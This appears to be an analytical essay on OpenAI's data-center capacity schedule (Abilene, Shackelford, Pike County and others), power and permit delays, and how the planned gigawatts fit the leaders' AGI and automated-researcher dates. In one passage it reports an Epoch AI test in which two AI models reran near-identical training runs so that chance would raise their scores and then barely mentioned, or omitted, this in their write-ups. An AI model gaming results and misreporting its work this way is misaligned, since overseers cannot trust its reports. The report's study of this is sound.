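*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures support Gardizy, who dates Altman's 230 megawatts to the start of 2024 rather than the start of 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below the 2 gigawatts that Altman had told staff to expect by the end of that year.

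Friar's totals probably leave out the computers that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them would add around 25%, or 50% at most. There is a good case for leaving them out, because OpenAI didn't pay for this computing before 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to switch such machines to research.

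The newest figures for 2026 are forecasts. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts for OpenAI by the end of the year. OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on them. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and media reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. If capacity rose steadily during 2025, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts:

$16 billion ÷ 1.25 GW ≈ $12.8 billion per gigawatt per year

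$50 billion ÷ $12.8 billion ≈ 3.9 GW on average during 2026

If capacity rose steadily from 1.9 gigawatts and averaged 3.9 over the year, it would end the year at 5.9. The real figure would be lower if part of the $50 billion went to deposits or to chips that weren't yet running.

### Abilene, building by building

The Abilene campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives this timeline:

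| Date | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 824 MW |

Epoch AI works out these dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show roofs, cooling equipment and the number of construction workers' cars parked outside, but not whether the chips are running. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four operating buildings and put the site at 0.6 gigawatts, including cooling. Oracle then posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 gigawatts on April 23.

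Oracle gave the firmest recent number on September 10, when Clay Magouyrk told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to the customer. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1, because Building 8 looked about as finished in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch allows seven months from that stage to operation. But Epoch's own timeline has Building 3 opening eight months after that stage, which would move Building 8 to late November. Oracle also described the campus that month as "nearly complete", which suggests that some work remained.

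The completed site would have the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, and the site itself uses the newer B200 and B300. Only two buildings were running when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, so the model's training can have used at most about 206 megawatts there.

Abilene has gone up quickly, but more slowly than outsiders expected. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass 1 gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Total power, which includes cooling, is typically about 1.3 times IT power. At that ratio, Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt only with the eighth building, about four months later than forecast. The site has also had outages when bad weather disrupted the electricity grid, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Data Center Knowledge.

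OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but dropped the expansion in early 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site instead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity in other locations, while ServerNews attributes the cut to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. A general fall in expected demand is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other contracts, which added more than 3 gigawatts in the 90 days before its April announcement. Financing may still have mattered, and how quickly Microsoft took the site suggests that the site itself was not the problem.

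### The other sites

In this table, a dash marks a figure the companies have not made clear. The final dates for the first six sites are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | Builder | Planned IT GW | Planned total GW | Running IT GW | First delivery | Final delivery | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.62 confirmed; 0.82 estimated | September 2025 | November 2026 | Last two buildings unconfirmed |
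| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 | August 2027 | November 2028 | Steel frames rising for three buildings in April 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0 | First building's shell due October 2026 | End of 2028 | Roofing under way in March 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 1.75 | 2.2 | 0 | – | End of 2028 | Possible power delay |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 0.99 | 1.4 | 0 | – | End of 2028 | Groundwork in March 2026 |
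| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0 | Third quarter of 2028 | End of 2028 | Two buildings about half roofed in July 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | – | Under 0.3 | 0 | – | – | Some land cleared by February 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8 | About 10 | 0 | 2028 | 2032 | Permits pending |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | – | 3.2 | 0 | 2028 | 2032 | Power contract delayed in August 2026 |
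| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 and partners | – | 1 | Not confirmed | 2026 | – | Under way in July 2026 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | Not confirmed | – | – | Under way in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nscale | – | – | 0 | – | – | Paused |
| Norway | – | – | – | 0 | – | – | Dropped |

Of the unfinished sites, Shackelford has the most detailed schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes each building's completion date from filings with the Texas licensing department and adds six months for installing and testing the computers. The first building's filing gives February 2027, so Epoch AI expects it to operate in August 2027. Vantage, the developer, had promised delivery of that building in late 2026, meaning handover to its tenant. The same building can therefore have "delivery" dates eight months or more apart without any change of plan.

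The finishing dates for New Mexico, Milam, Michigan and Wisconsin are less precise. Epoch AI gives December 31, 2028 for all four, for different reasons:

- In New Mexico, a stormwater permit gives the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year because of how little was standing in June 2026.
- Comparable sites took two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 gigawatt, which would suggest early 2028 for Milam. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* again adds a year, since delays are more common than early finishes.
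- The utility DTE plans to supply full power in Michigan by December 2027 but can extend that by a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*.
- In Wisconsin the date comes from an environmental analysis, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. The data center directory Baxtel lists three buildings for the third quarter of 2028 and the fourth for the last quarter.

The first three dates leave some room for an early finish. But the four sites have 4.5 gigawatts of IT power in total, and if all four were a month late, most of that capacity could arrive in 2029 instead of 2028.

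Earlier announcements were much more optimistic. In September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reported that Shackelford and New Mexico were both expected in 2026. OpenAI also said Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam to be completed at the end of 2028. In April, it saw no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for AI servers. Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

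### Electricity and permits

Many of these delays come from the difficulty of getting electricity. Grid connections can take years, so several developers chose to generate power on site and then had to compete for scarce turbines. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes the substitutes they found. Vantage ordered more than 670 engines, totaling 2.58 gigawatts, for Shackelford. The New Mexico developers chose 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom, whose earlier commercial installations usually produced only a few megawatts.

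New Mexico is the riskiest of the Stargate sites already under construction. It has no public plan to connect to the grid, according to Cleanview, so if its fuel cells arrive late, finished buildings will have no power. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that in September 2026 Oracle warned people involved in the project that the power supply might be late. Oracle kept its planned start date. Stargate's troubles are partly those of the whole industry. The same article cites a count of at least 47 large US data center projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities refused, during 2026.

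In Pike County, OpenAI can power the first 800 megawatts largely from existing grid equipment. The rest of the 8 gigawatts of IT capacity needs new power plants and about 50 miles of high-voltage line. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) reports that the developer plans 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation but was seeking approval in August for a first plant of about 2 gigawatts. That plant should start construction in early 2027 and begin supplying power in phases from the third quarter of 2028.

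Federal agencies aimed to finish key permit reviews for the Ohio project by late December 2026. In July, local news outlets reported that Ohio's environmental agency had found a water-quality application incomplete and wanted more information about wetlands and endangered species. This shows how incomplete paperwork could delay a project with strong federal support, although the agency had not refused the application.

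OpenAI's site in Georgia, Project Camellia, also lacks permissions that its plan depends on. The project needs a 25-year electricity agreement with the utility Georgia Power, but state regulators signaled in August 2026 that they would object to the contract as written. The utility then postponed the start of the agreement and had until August 26 to satisfy them, according to Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. The regulators' objection matters more than the 12-day delay to a project that starts in 2028, because they could demand terms that make the power more expensive or slower to arrive.

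Voters have become another obstacle. On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI promised to protect other electricity customers from the cost of canceled projects and to publish its construction plans before building. OpenAI also promised to draw less power when the grid is under strain, which would slightly reduce the computing it gets from each site. New restrictions would probably hurt sites that don't yet have all their permits, such as Pike County, the most, so they threaten capacity planned for 2028 and later more than capacity due in 2027.

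### Projects abroad

The projects outside the United States add little capacity that OpenAI can count on. The largest is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI announced in May 2025 with the Emirati company G42 and others. The infrastructure company Introl reported that the cluster was expected to open in 2026. In July 2026, ServerNews listed the Emirati and South Korean projects as under way. It has also reported an Iranian threat to destroy the Abu Dhabi site.

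OpenAI paused its British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway, according to tokenfeed's *OpenAI hits 10 gigawatts of compute three years early* (2026). ServerNews describes both projects as unsuccessful. OpenAI announced an Argentine project in October 2025, but it is too early to include in a delivery schedule.

### Renting more from cloud companies

As the joint venture stalled, OpenAI relied more on cloud companies. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) describes a move toward Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle during the 17 months Chris Malone ran OpenAI's data centers, before he left in August 2026. According to 史, OpenAI also hired Brent Mayo, who had helped build xAI's first Colossus data center, to make sure its cloud partners finish on time.

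OpenAI is also designing a site itself for the first time, in Georgia. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presents this as a way for OpenAI to fit a data center to its workloads while still renting from many suppliers. OpenAI had already said in April that its financing and partnerships "may evolve" as long as capacity arrived on time.

The move to cloud companies makes total capacity less sensitive to trouble at any one site, but also harder to check. Satellites can track eight buildings in Abilene, but they can't show which racks OpenAI is renting in a Microsoft data center. Renting doesn't always avoid construction, either. OpenAI has contracted for 6 gigawatts from Oracle, and in July most of it was reportedly still in development.

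### The delivery schedule by year

Adding up the dated US sites gives this schedule, in gigawatts of IT power at the end of each year:

| End of | Abilene | Shackelford | New Mexico, Milam, Michigan and Wisconsin | Pike County | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No finished site | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

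Some buildings at the four sites will probably open before the rest of their campus, so the 2027 total is somewhat low. Milam's first building, for example, could be running in the spring of 2027 if SB Energy finished the shell in October and the computers took six months to install. Even so, these sites should bring OpenAI several times as much new capacity in 2028 as in 2026 and 2027 combined.

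Power alone also understates the increase in computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projects about 2.6 million H100-equivalents per IT gigawatt at Shackelford, compared with 1.2 million at Abilene.

### Low and high estimates of total capacity

OpenAI's total includes cloud data centers that don't appear in the schedule, and its forecasts are far above the site totals. OpenAI told investors in April that it would reach a "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, according to Quartz, although Epoch AI says this internal forecast is for 2027 and uses 12 gigawatts as an example. The plan for 2030 is 30 gigawatts. When OpenAI told investors this, it had identified just over 8 and had prospects for another 14, Kim reports, so it still had to find about 8.

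The estimates below are for total power at the end of each year. They treat Friar's figures as total power, although she doesn't specify the unit.

| End of | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 GW | 6 GW |
| 2027 | 5 GW | 12 GW |
| 2028 | 7 GW | 20 GW |
| 2030 | 15 GW | 30 GW |

The low estimate starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of 2025, of which Abilene supplied about 0.3 and other data centers 1.6. Those other data centers added about 1 gigawatt during 2025, and the low estimate assumes that they keep adding 1 gigawatt a year. It then adds the Stargate sites, with every unfinished building six months later than Epoch AI expects, a somewhat longer delay than Abilene's four months:

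- **2026:** 2.6 GW elsewhere + 0.9 GW from six buildings at Abilene = 3.5 GW
- **2027:** 3.6 GW elsewhere + 1.2 GW from all of Abilene = 4.8 GW
- **2028:** 4.6 GW elsewhere + 1.2 GW from Abilene + 1.4 GW from seven buildings at Shackelford = 7.2 GW
- **2030:** 6.6 GW elsewhere + 7.1 GW from Abilene, Shackelford, Milam, Michigan and Wisconsin + 1 GW from the first phase in Pike County = 14.7 GW

This leaves out New Mexico, Georgia, Lordstown, the projects abroad and the rest of Pike County.

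The high estimate uses the highest outside forecast for 2026, Epoch AI's example of 12 gigawatts for 2027, and OpenAI's plan for 2030. For 2028, it starts with the 12 gigawatts from 2027, adds the 8.5 gigawatts of total power that the Stargate sites and Pike County should gain that year, and rounds the sum down to 20 gigawatts.

For 2026 the high estimate looks closer, because OpenAI's expected spending points to nearly 6 gigawatts. The 12 gigawatts for 2027 are much harder to explain. Abilene and three Shackelford buildings would supply only 1.8 gigawatts, so other data centers would have to supply about 10, compared with 1.6 at the end of 2025. New Mexico, Milam and Michigan would add 4.8 gigawatts if they all finished a year before Epoch AI's dates, but the satellite images make that unlikely, especially in New Mexico.

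The low estimate probably understates how much the cloud companies will supply from 2027 on. Amazon has agreed to supply 2 gigawatts. The $250 billion Microsoft contract would pay for a little over 3 gigawatts for six years at the Oracle contract's average price. Together these would supply more than the 5 gigawatts the low estimate adds outside the Stargate sites between 2025 and 2030, before counting CoreWeave, Cerebras or TensorWave.

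## Comparing the delivery schedule with OpenAI's stated AI dates

OpenAI's leaders have given dates for superintelligence, AGI and automated AI research, sometimes as forecasts and sometimes as goals. The goals are weaker evidence of their timelines than the forecasts, because a company can announce a goal that it has only a fair chance of meeting.

### The dates OpenAI's leaders have given

| Said in | By | Claim | Kind | Implied date |
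|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever | AI could pass expert level in most fields within ten years | Possibility | By 2033 |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Possibility | About 2030–2035 |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI during Trump's term | Forecast | By January 2029 |
| June 2025 | Altman | AI that finds novel insights, then capable robots | Forecast | 2026 and 2027 |
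| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Intern-level AI research assistant | Goal | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Automated AI researcher | Goal | March 2028 |
| October 2025 | Pachocki | Superintelligence less than a decade away | Possibility | By 2035 |
| February 2026 | Altman | Early superintelligence in a couple of years | Possibility | About 2028 |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | Possibility | March 2028 |

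The phrase "a few thousand days" comes from Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", where he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in that time but could take longer. Two thousand days after the essay's publication is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035.

Altman gave his clearest date for AGI about two weeks before the Stargate announcement, when he said in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview that it would probably arrive during Trump's term. In his essay "Reflections", published the same month, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he named no year. The interview is better evidence of a short timeline than anything in the Stargate release.

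Altman later preferred to talk about research milestones. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that, when asked on the October 2025 livestream when AGI would arrive, he called it a transition and instead offered the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it could bring AGI closer. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

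Altman was cautious about both milestones. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling them "plausible" on the livestream, and he wrote on X that OpenAI might "totally fail".

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but changed its description of what should exist by then. In October 2025, Pachocki described the goal as a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects, according to The Decoder. In June 2026, he and Altman said that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September, OpenAI again aimed for an automated researcher, but one working under human supervision. If AI did 30% of the research in March 2028, OpenAI could reasonably say it had achieved what it described in June, but not what Pachocki described in October 2025.

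Altman gave his earliest date for superintelligence in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He said early versions might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. That same month, OpenAI gave investors its lower compute target of $600 billion, so its spending figures didn't always rise when its leaders gave earlier dates.

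One of OpenAI's forecasts, that AI would find novel insights in 2026, has already come true. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company's newest models have produced results on open mathematics problems.

### Whether OpenAI met its September 2026 goal

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

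This definition is easier to test than what OpenAI's leaders said a year earlier, when The Decoder described the intern as a system that would "significantly accelerate" human research. But OpenAI published the definition along with its claim to have met it, so it could have chosen a standard its models already reached.

OpenAI supported the claim with data on how its researchers used coding agents:

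- By mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.
- Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.
- In the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4–8 hours.

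The first two figures measure how much the agents ran, not how much useful work they did, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as many hours as one that succeeds. The interventions are consistent with "human direction", but tasks of 4–8 hours are shorter than the multi-day tasks in OpenAI's definition. Experiments per researcher also rose, although OpenAI notes that researchers had much more compute. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

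OpenAI's models had done some substantial research work by then. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released in July, had trained a smaller model called Luna after its initial training stage, working from a fairly vague prompt. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that threshold as having the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, so a model could be a useful intern without reaching it.

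Epoch AI ran the most relevant outside test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

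Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and Epoch credited it with 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

This is a better test of the March 2028 goal than of the intern goal, because the models had to come up with the idea themselves, without direction. GPT-6 Astra's result is more relevant to the intern goal. The model had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so its task was closer to implementing a known method, which is the kind of well-defined task an intern should manage. It scored higher than the other models but still didn't match the original method.

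Other tests point to the same weakness in independent research. In CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, agents worked on research questions and wrote papers, which the original researchers graded and rejected (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, updated its measure of how long a task models can complete, using tests covered in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, even though the models kept improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks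 from Epoch AI's own work.

OpenAI probably met its goal of building an AI intern, as it defined that goal. Its researchers delegate a lot of well-defined work to agents, and most of the outside tests required more independence than an intern needs. But OpenAI's claim rests on its own measurements, and the outside tests show that people still have to check the results carefully. Going from this intern to a researcher that can choose and finish its own projects by March 2028 would be a large step.

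The best evidence that AI could take that step in time comes from Anthropic. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research there and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

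Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be late 2027, before OpenAI's March 2028 goal and before most of its planned computers arrive. If OpenAI's research is speeding up in the same way, the March 2028 goal could be too cautious. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

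### How much capacity arrives by each date

The low and high estimates of OpenAI's total capacity were for the end of each year. Assuming steady growth between those points gives these figures for the dates its leaders have named:

| Date | What OpenAI's leaders said might exist | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | AI research intern | 3–5 GW |
| March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | 5.5–14 GW |
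| End of 2028 | Early superintelligence; AGI by the following month | 7–20 GW |
| March 2030 | Superintelligence, if "a few thousand days" means 2,000 | 12–26 GW |
| End of 2030 | No milestone, but the planned date for 30 GW | 15–30 GW |

OpenAI would have 18% to 47% of its planned 30 gigawatts in March 2028, and the other 53% to 82% would arrive later. The share arriving later is probably toward the upper end of its range, because the estimate assumes steady growth within each year, while Epoch AI expects four large Stargate sites to finish only at the end of 2028. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the share of computing capacity that arrives after March 2028 is larger than the share of electrical power.

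The share of capacity that should arrive after March 2028 is larger still at the Stargate sites and the Pike County campus, at roughly nine-tenths. Abilene, Shackelford, Milam, New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pike County have a planned total of about 14.7 IT gigawatts, of which only about 1.2 should be running at the end of 2027.

### Whether the late capacity contradicts the dates

The schedule would contradict the March 2028 goal if OpenAI needed the late capacity to reach it. The intern goal gives a rough idea of scale, since Altman wrote in October 2025 that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". Oracle planned about 400,000 chips for Abilene's eight buildings, so the six that were open in September 2026 would hold about 300,000. The intern could therefore have run on that campus alone, using about 0.6 IT gigawatts of the 3–5 gigawatts OpenAI probably had in total.

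An automated researcher might need far more than that. But OpenAI has not said it needs 30 gigawatts to build one, and it set the March 2028 date knowing most of the capacity would come later.

OpenAI didn't choose all of the delays at the Stargate sites. A company that wanted all 30 gigawatts by early 2028 couldn't have bought them, so the delivery dates at these sites are better evidence about power supplies than about anyone's AI timeline.

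The Ohio lease is more informative because OpenAI signed it in August 2026, three weeks before announcing its research intern, and knew then that most of the campus would open after March 2028. OpenAI gave "frontier training" as one of the purposes, so its leaders apparently expect to be training new models in the early 2030s. That expectation easily fits an automated researcher that arrives in 2028 and then needs computers for its experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that one system built in 2028 would make further large training runs unnecessary.

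### Capacity for running AGI widely

OpenAI's descriptions of its plans fit better with the late capacity being for running advanced AI on a large scale. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki listed giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of the company's three main goals. They also wrote that OpenAI was entering a phase where the main problem was making advanced AI abundant and affordable.

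Thirty gigawatts would fall well short of that goal. Divided among 8.2 billion people, it comes to 3.7 watts each, less than a small LED bulb uses. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Shackelford, 30 gigawatts would provide as much computing power as about 60 million H100 chips, or about one for every 140 people. People would not all use their AGI at once, and later chips will be more efficient, but OpenAI would also need some of the capacity for training. So if OpenAI means the goal literally, it could use all the planned capacity, however soon AGI arrives.

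Automated research could also use a lot of capacity. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on research as AI removes other bottlenecks. But its use of agents is still small relative to its compute budget. Researchers in the top tenth by usage each use more than $7,000 of inference a day, or $1.75 million over 250 working days. Even a hypothetical 1,000 researchers at that rate would use $1.75 billion a year, about 3.5% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI would need to use agents far more heavily before research alone could fill the sites opening after 2028.

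But a leader who expected only better chatbots would also want to run them for billions of people. So this reading makes the late capacity compatible with a short timeline, but it gives little reason to think OpenAI's leaders expect one.

### Capacity as insurance against missing the dates

OpenAI may also want the late capacity in case its dates are wrong. If its automated researcher isn't ready in March 2028, the company could use the extra computers to train larger models and try again, and to earn money from ordinary products in the meantime. Altman had considered this possibility, since he said OpenAI might "totally fail".

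A company buying insurance would prefer commitments it could leave, such as the Nvidia letter of intent and the five later gigawatts from AMD. The Oracle contract and the Ohio lease are much harder to leave, and they would be very expensive if they were only insurance. They make more sense if OpenAI's leaders expect to use the computers whether or not they meet their goal.

OpenAI's purchases after March 2028 could help distinguish the two explanations. If it meets its goal and the late capacity was mainly insurance, it should be less interested in exercising its remaining options. If it wants the capacity for running AGI, it should exercise them and look for more. A small test came after OpenAI announced the research intern, when it kept buying compute, signing the TensorWave contract in November 2026. But an intern is a much smaller achievement than an automated researcher, and growing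 demand for existing products could explain the contract equally well.

### How limits on superintelligence fit capacity due in the 2030s

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman still consider it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

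Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki had proposed this a week earlier and published perplexity scores for OpenAI's models. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Neither proposal gives a number for this limit, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the rules.

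Such limits are compatible with planning 30 gigawatts, because they would restrict how capable a model is, not how many copies a company runs or how many customers it serves. OpenAI could fill its data centers in the 2030s with models that stay below the limit.

OpenAI has already seen computing shift from restricted models to others. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that compute subject to new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This shows that a limit on the strongest models need not leave computers idle, although one week at one company is weak evidence for what would happen across an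 industry over several years.

Limits could make the contracts harder to pay for. Bernstein expects OpenAI's payments to reach $184 billion in 2031. If a limit stopped OpenAI from releasing better models that year, the company would still owe the money for capacity already delivered and would have to earn it from its existing models. Rivals might match those models, which would push prices down. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in limits that loosen over time and also bind its competitors, and the proposal has both features.

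The proposal gives little indication of when OpenAI's leaders expect superintelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already called for special oversight of such systems in 2023, when they thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They also wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits on these systems, according to The Decoder.

It does add another way to reconcile the schedule with a short timeline. OpenAI's leaders could expect to be *able* to build superintelligence by 2028 but not to have adequate safeguards until the 2030s. In the meantime, they would still want computers to run the models that the limits allowed.

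## Comparing the planned gigawatts with compute estimates for transformative AI

OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing by 2030, but it has not said how much computing AGI or superintelligence would require. Others have published estimates, mostly in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Converting gigawatts to FLOP can give results that differ more than tenfold, depending on the assumptions.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

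The total for one training run is:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. The chips lose the rest while waiting for data or for each other.

For one IT gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation at Abilene, these inputs are reasonable:

- 500,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips and 10% more for other computing equipment, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Abilene's planned 400,000 chips on 0.82 IT gigawatts give nearly the same density.
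- 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the figure used by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*.
- 35% utilization. Epoch AI has seen 17% to 55% in past training runs.
- 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which is typical of recent large runs.

500,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 190 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* gives for GPT-4. Raising only the utilization from 17% to 55% increases the result from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

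Published conversions often use different units. A gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling, runs only about 370,000 of these chips. The chips also perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Epoch AI's conversion uses total power, 8-bit numbers and 30% utilization, and gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP from 10 gigawatts in 100 days. Its result per gigawatt, 5 × 10²⁷, is close to the one above mainly because the smaller number of chips partly cancels the higher speed.

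Newer chips raise the total even though a gigawatt powers fewer of them. Dean expected each chip in the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw about 3,300 watts. A gigawatt would run 300,000 of these chips and deliver 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 100 days. Epoch AI's projection of 2.6 million H100-equivalents per IT gigawatt at Shackelford gives 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

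| IT power | Blackwell chips | Newer chips, as projected for Shackelford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5 GW | 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 23 GW (about 30 GW of total power) | 8.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

### How much of the power one run could use

The last row assumes that OpenAI uses all its computers to train a single model for 100 days and serves no customers in the meantime. Epoch AI suggested in a 2024 study that a company might devote up to 80% of its capacity to one run, if it started the run before it needed the computers for anything else. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, and notes that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

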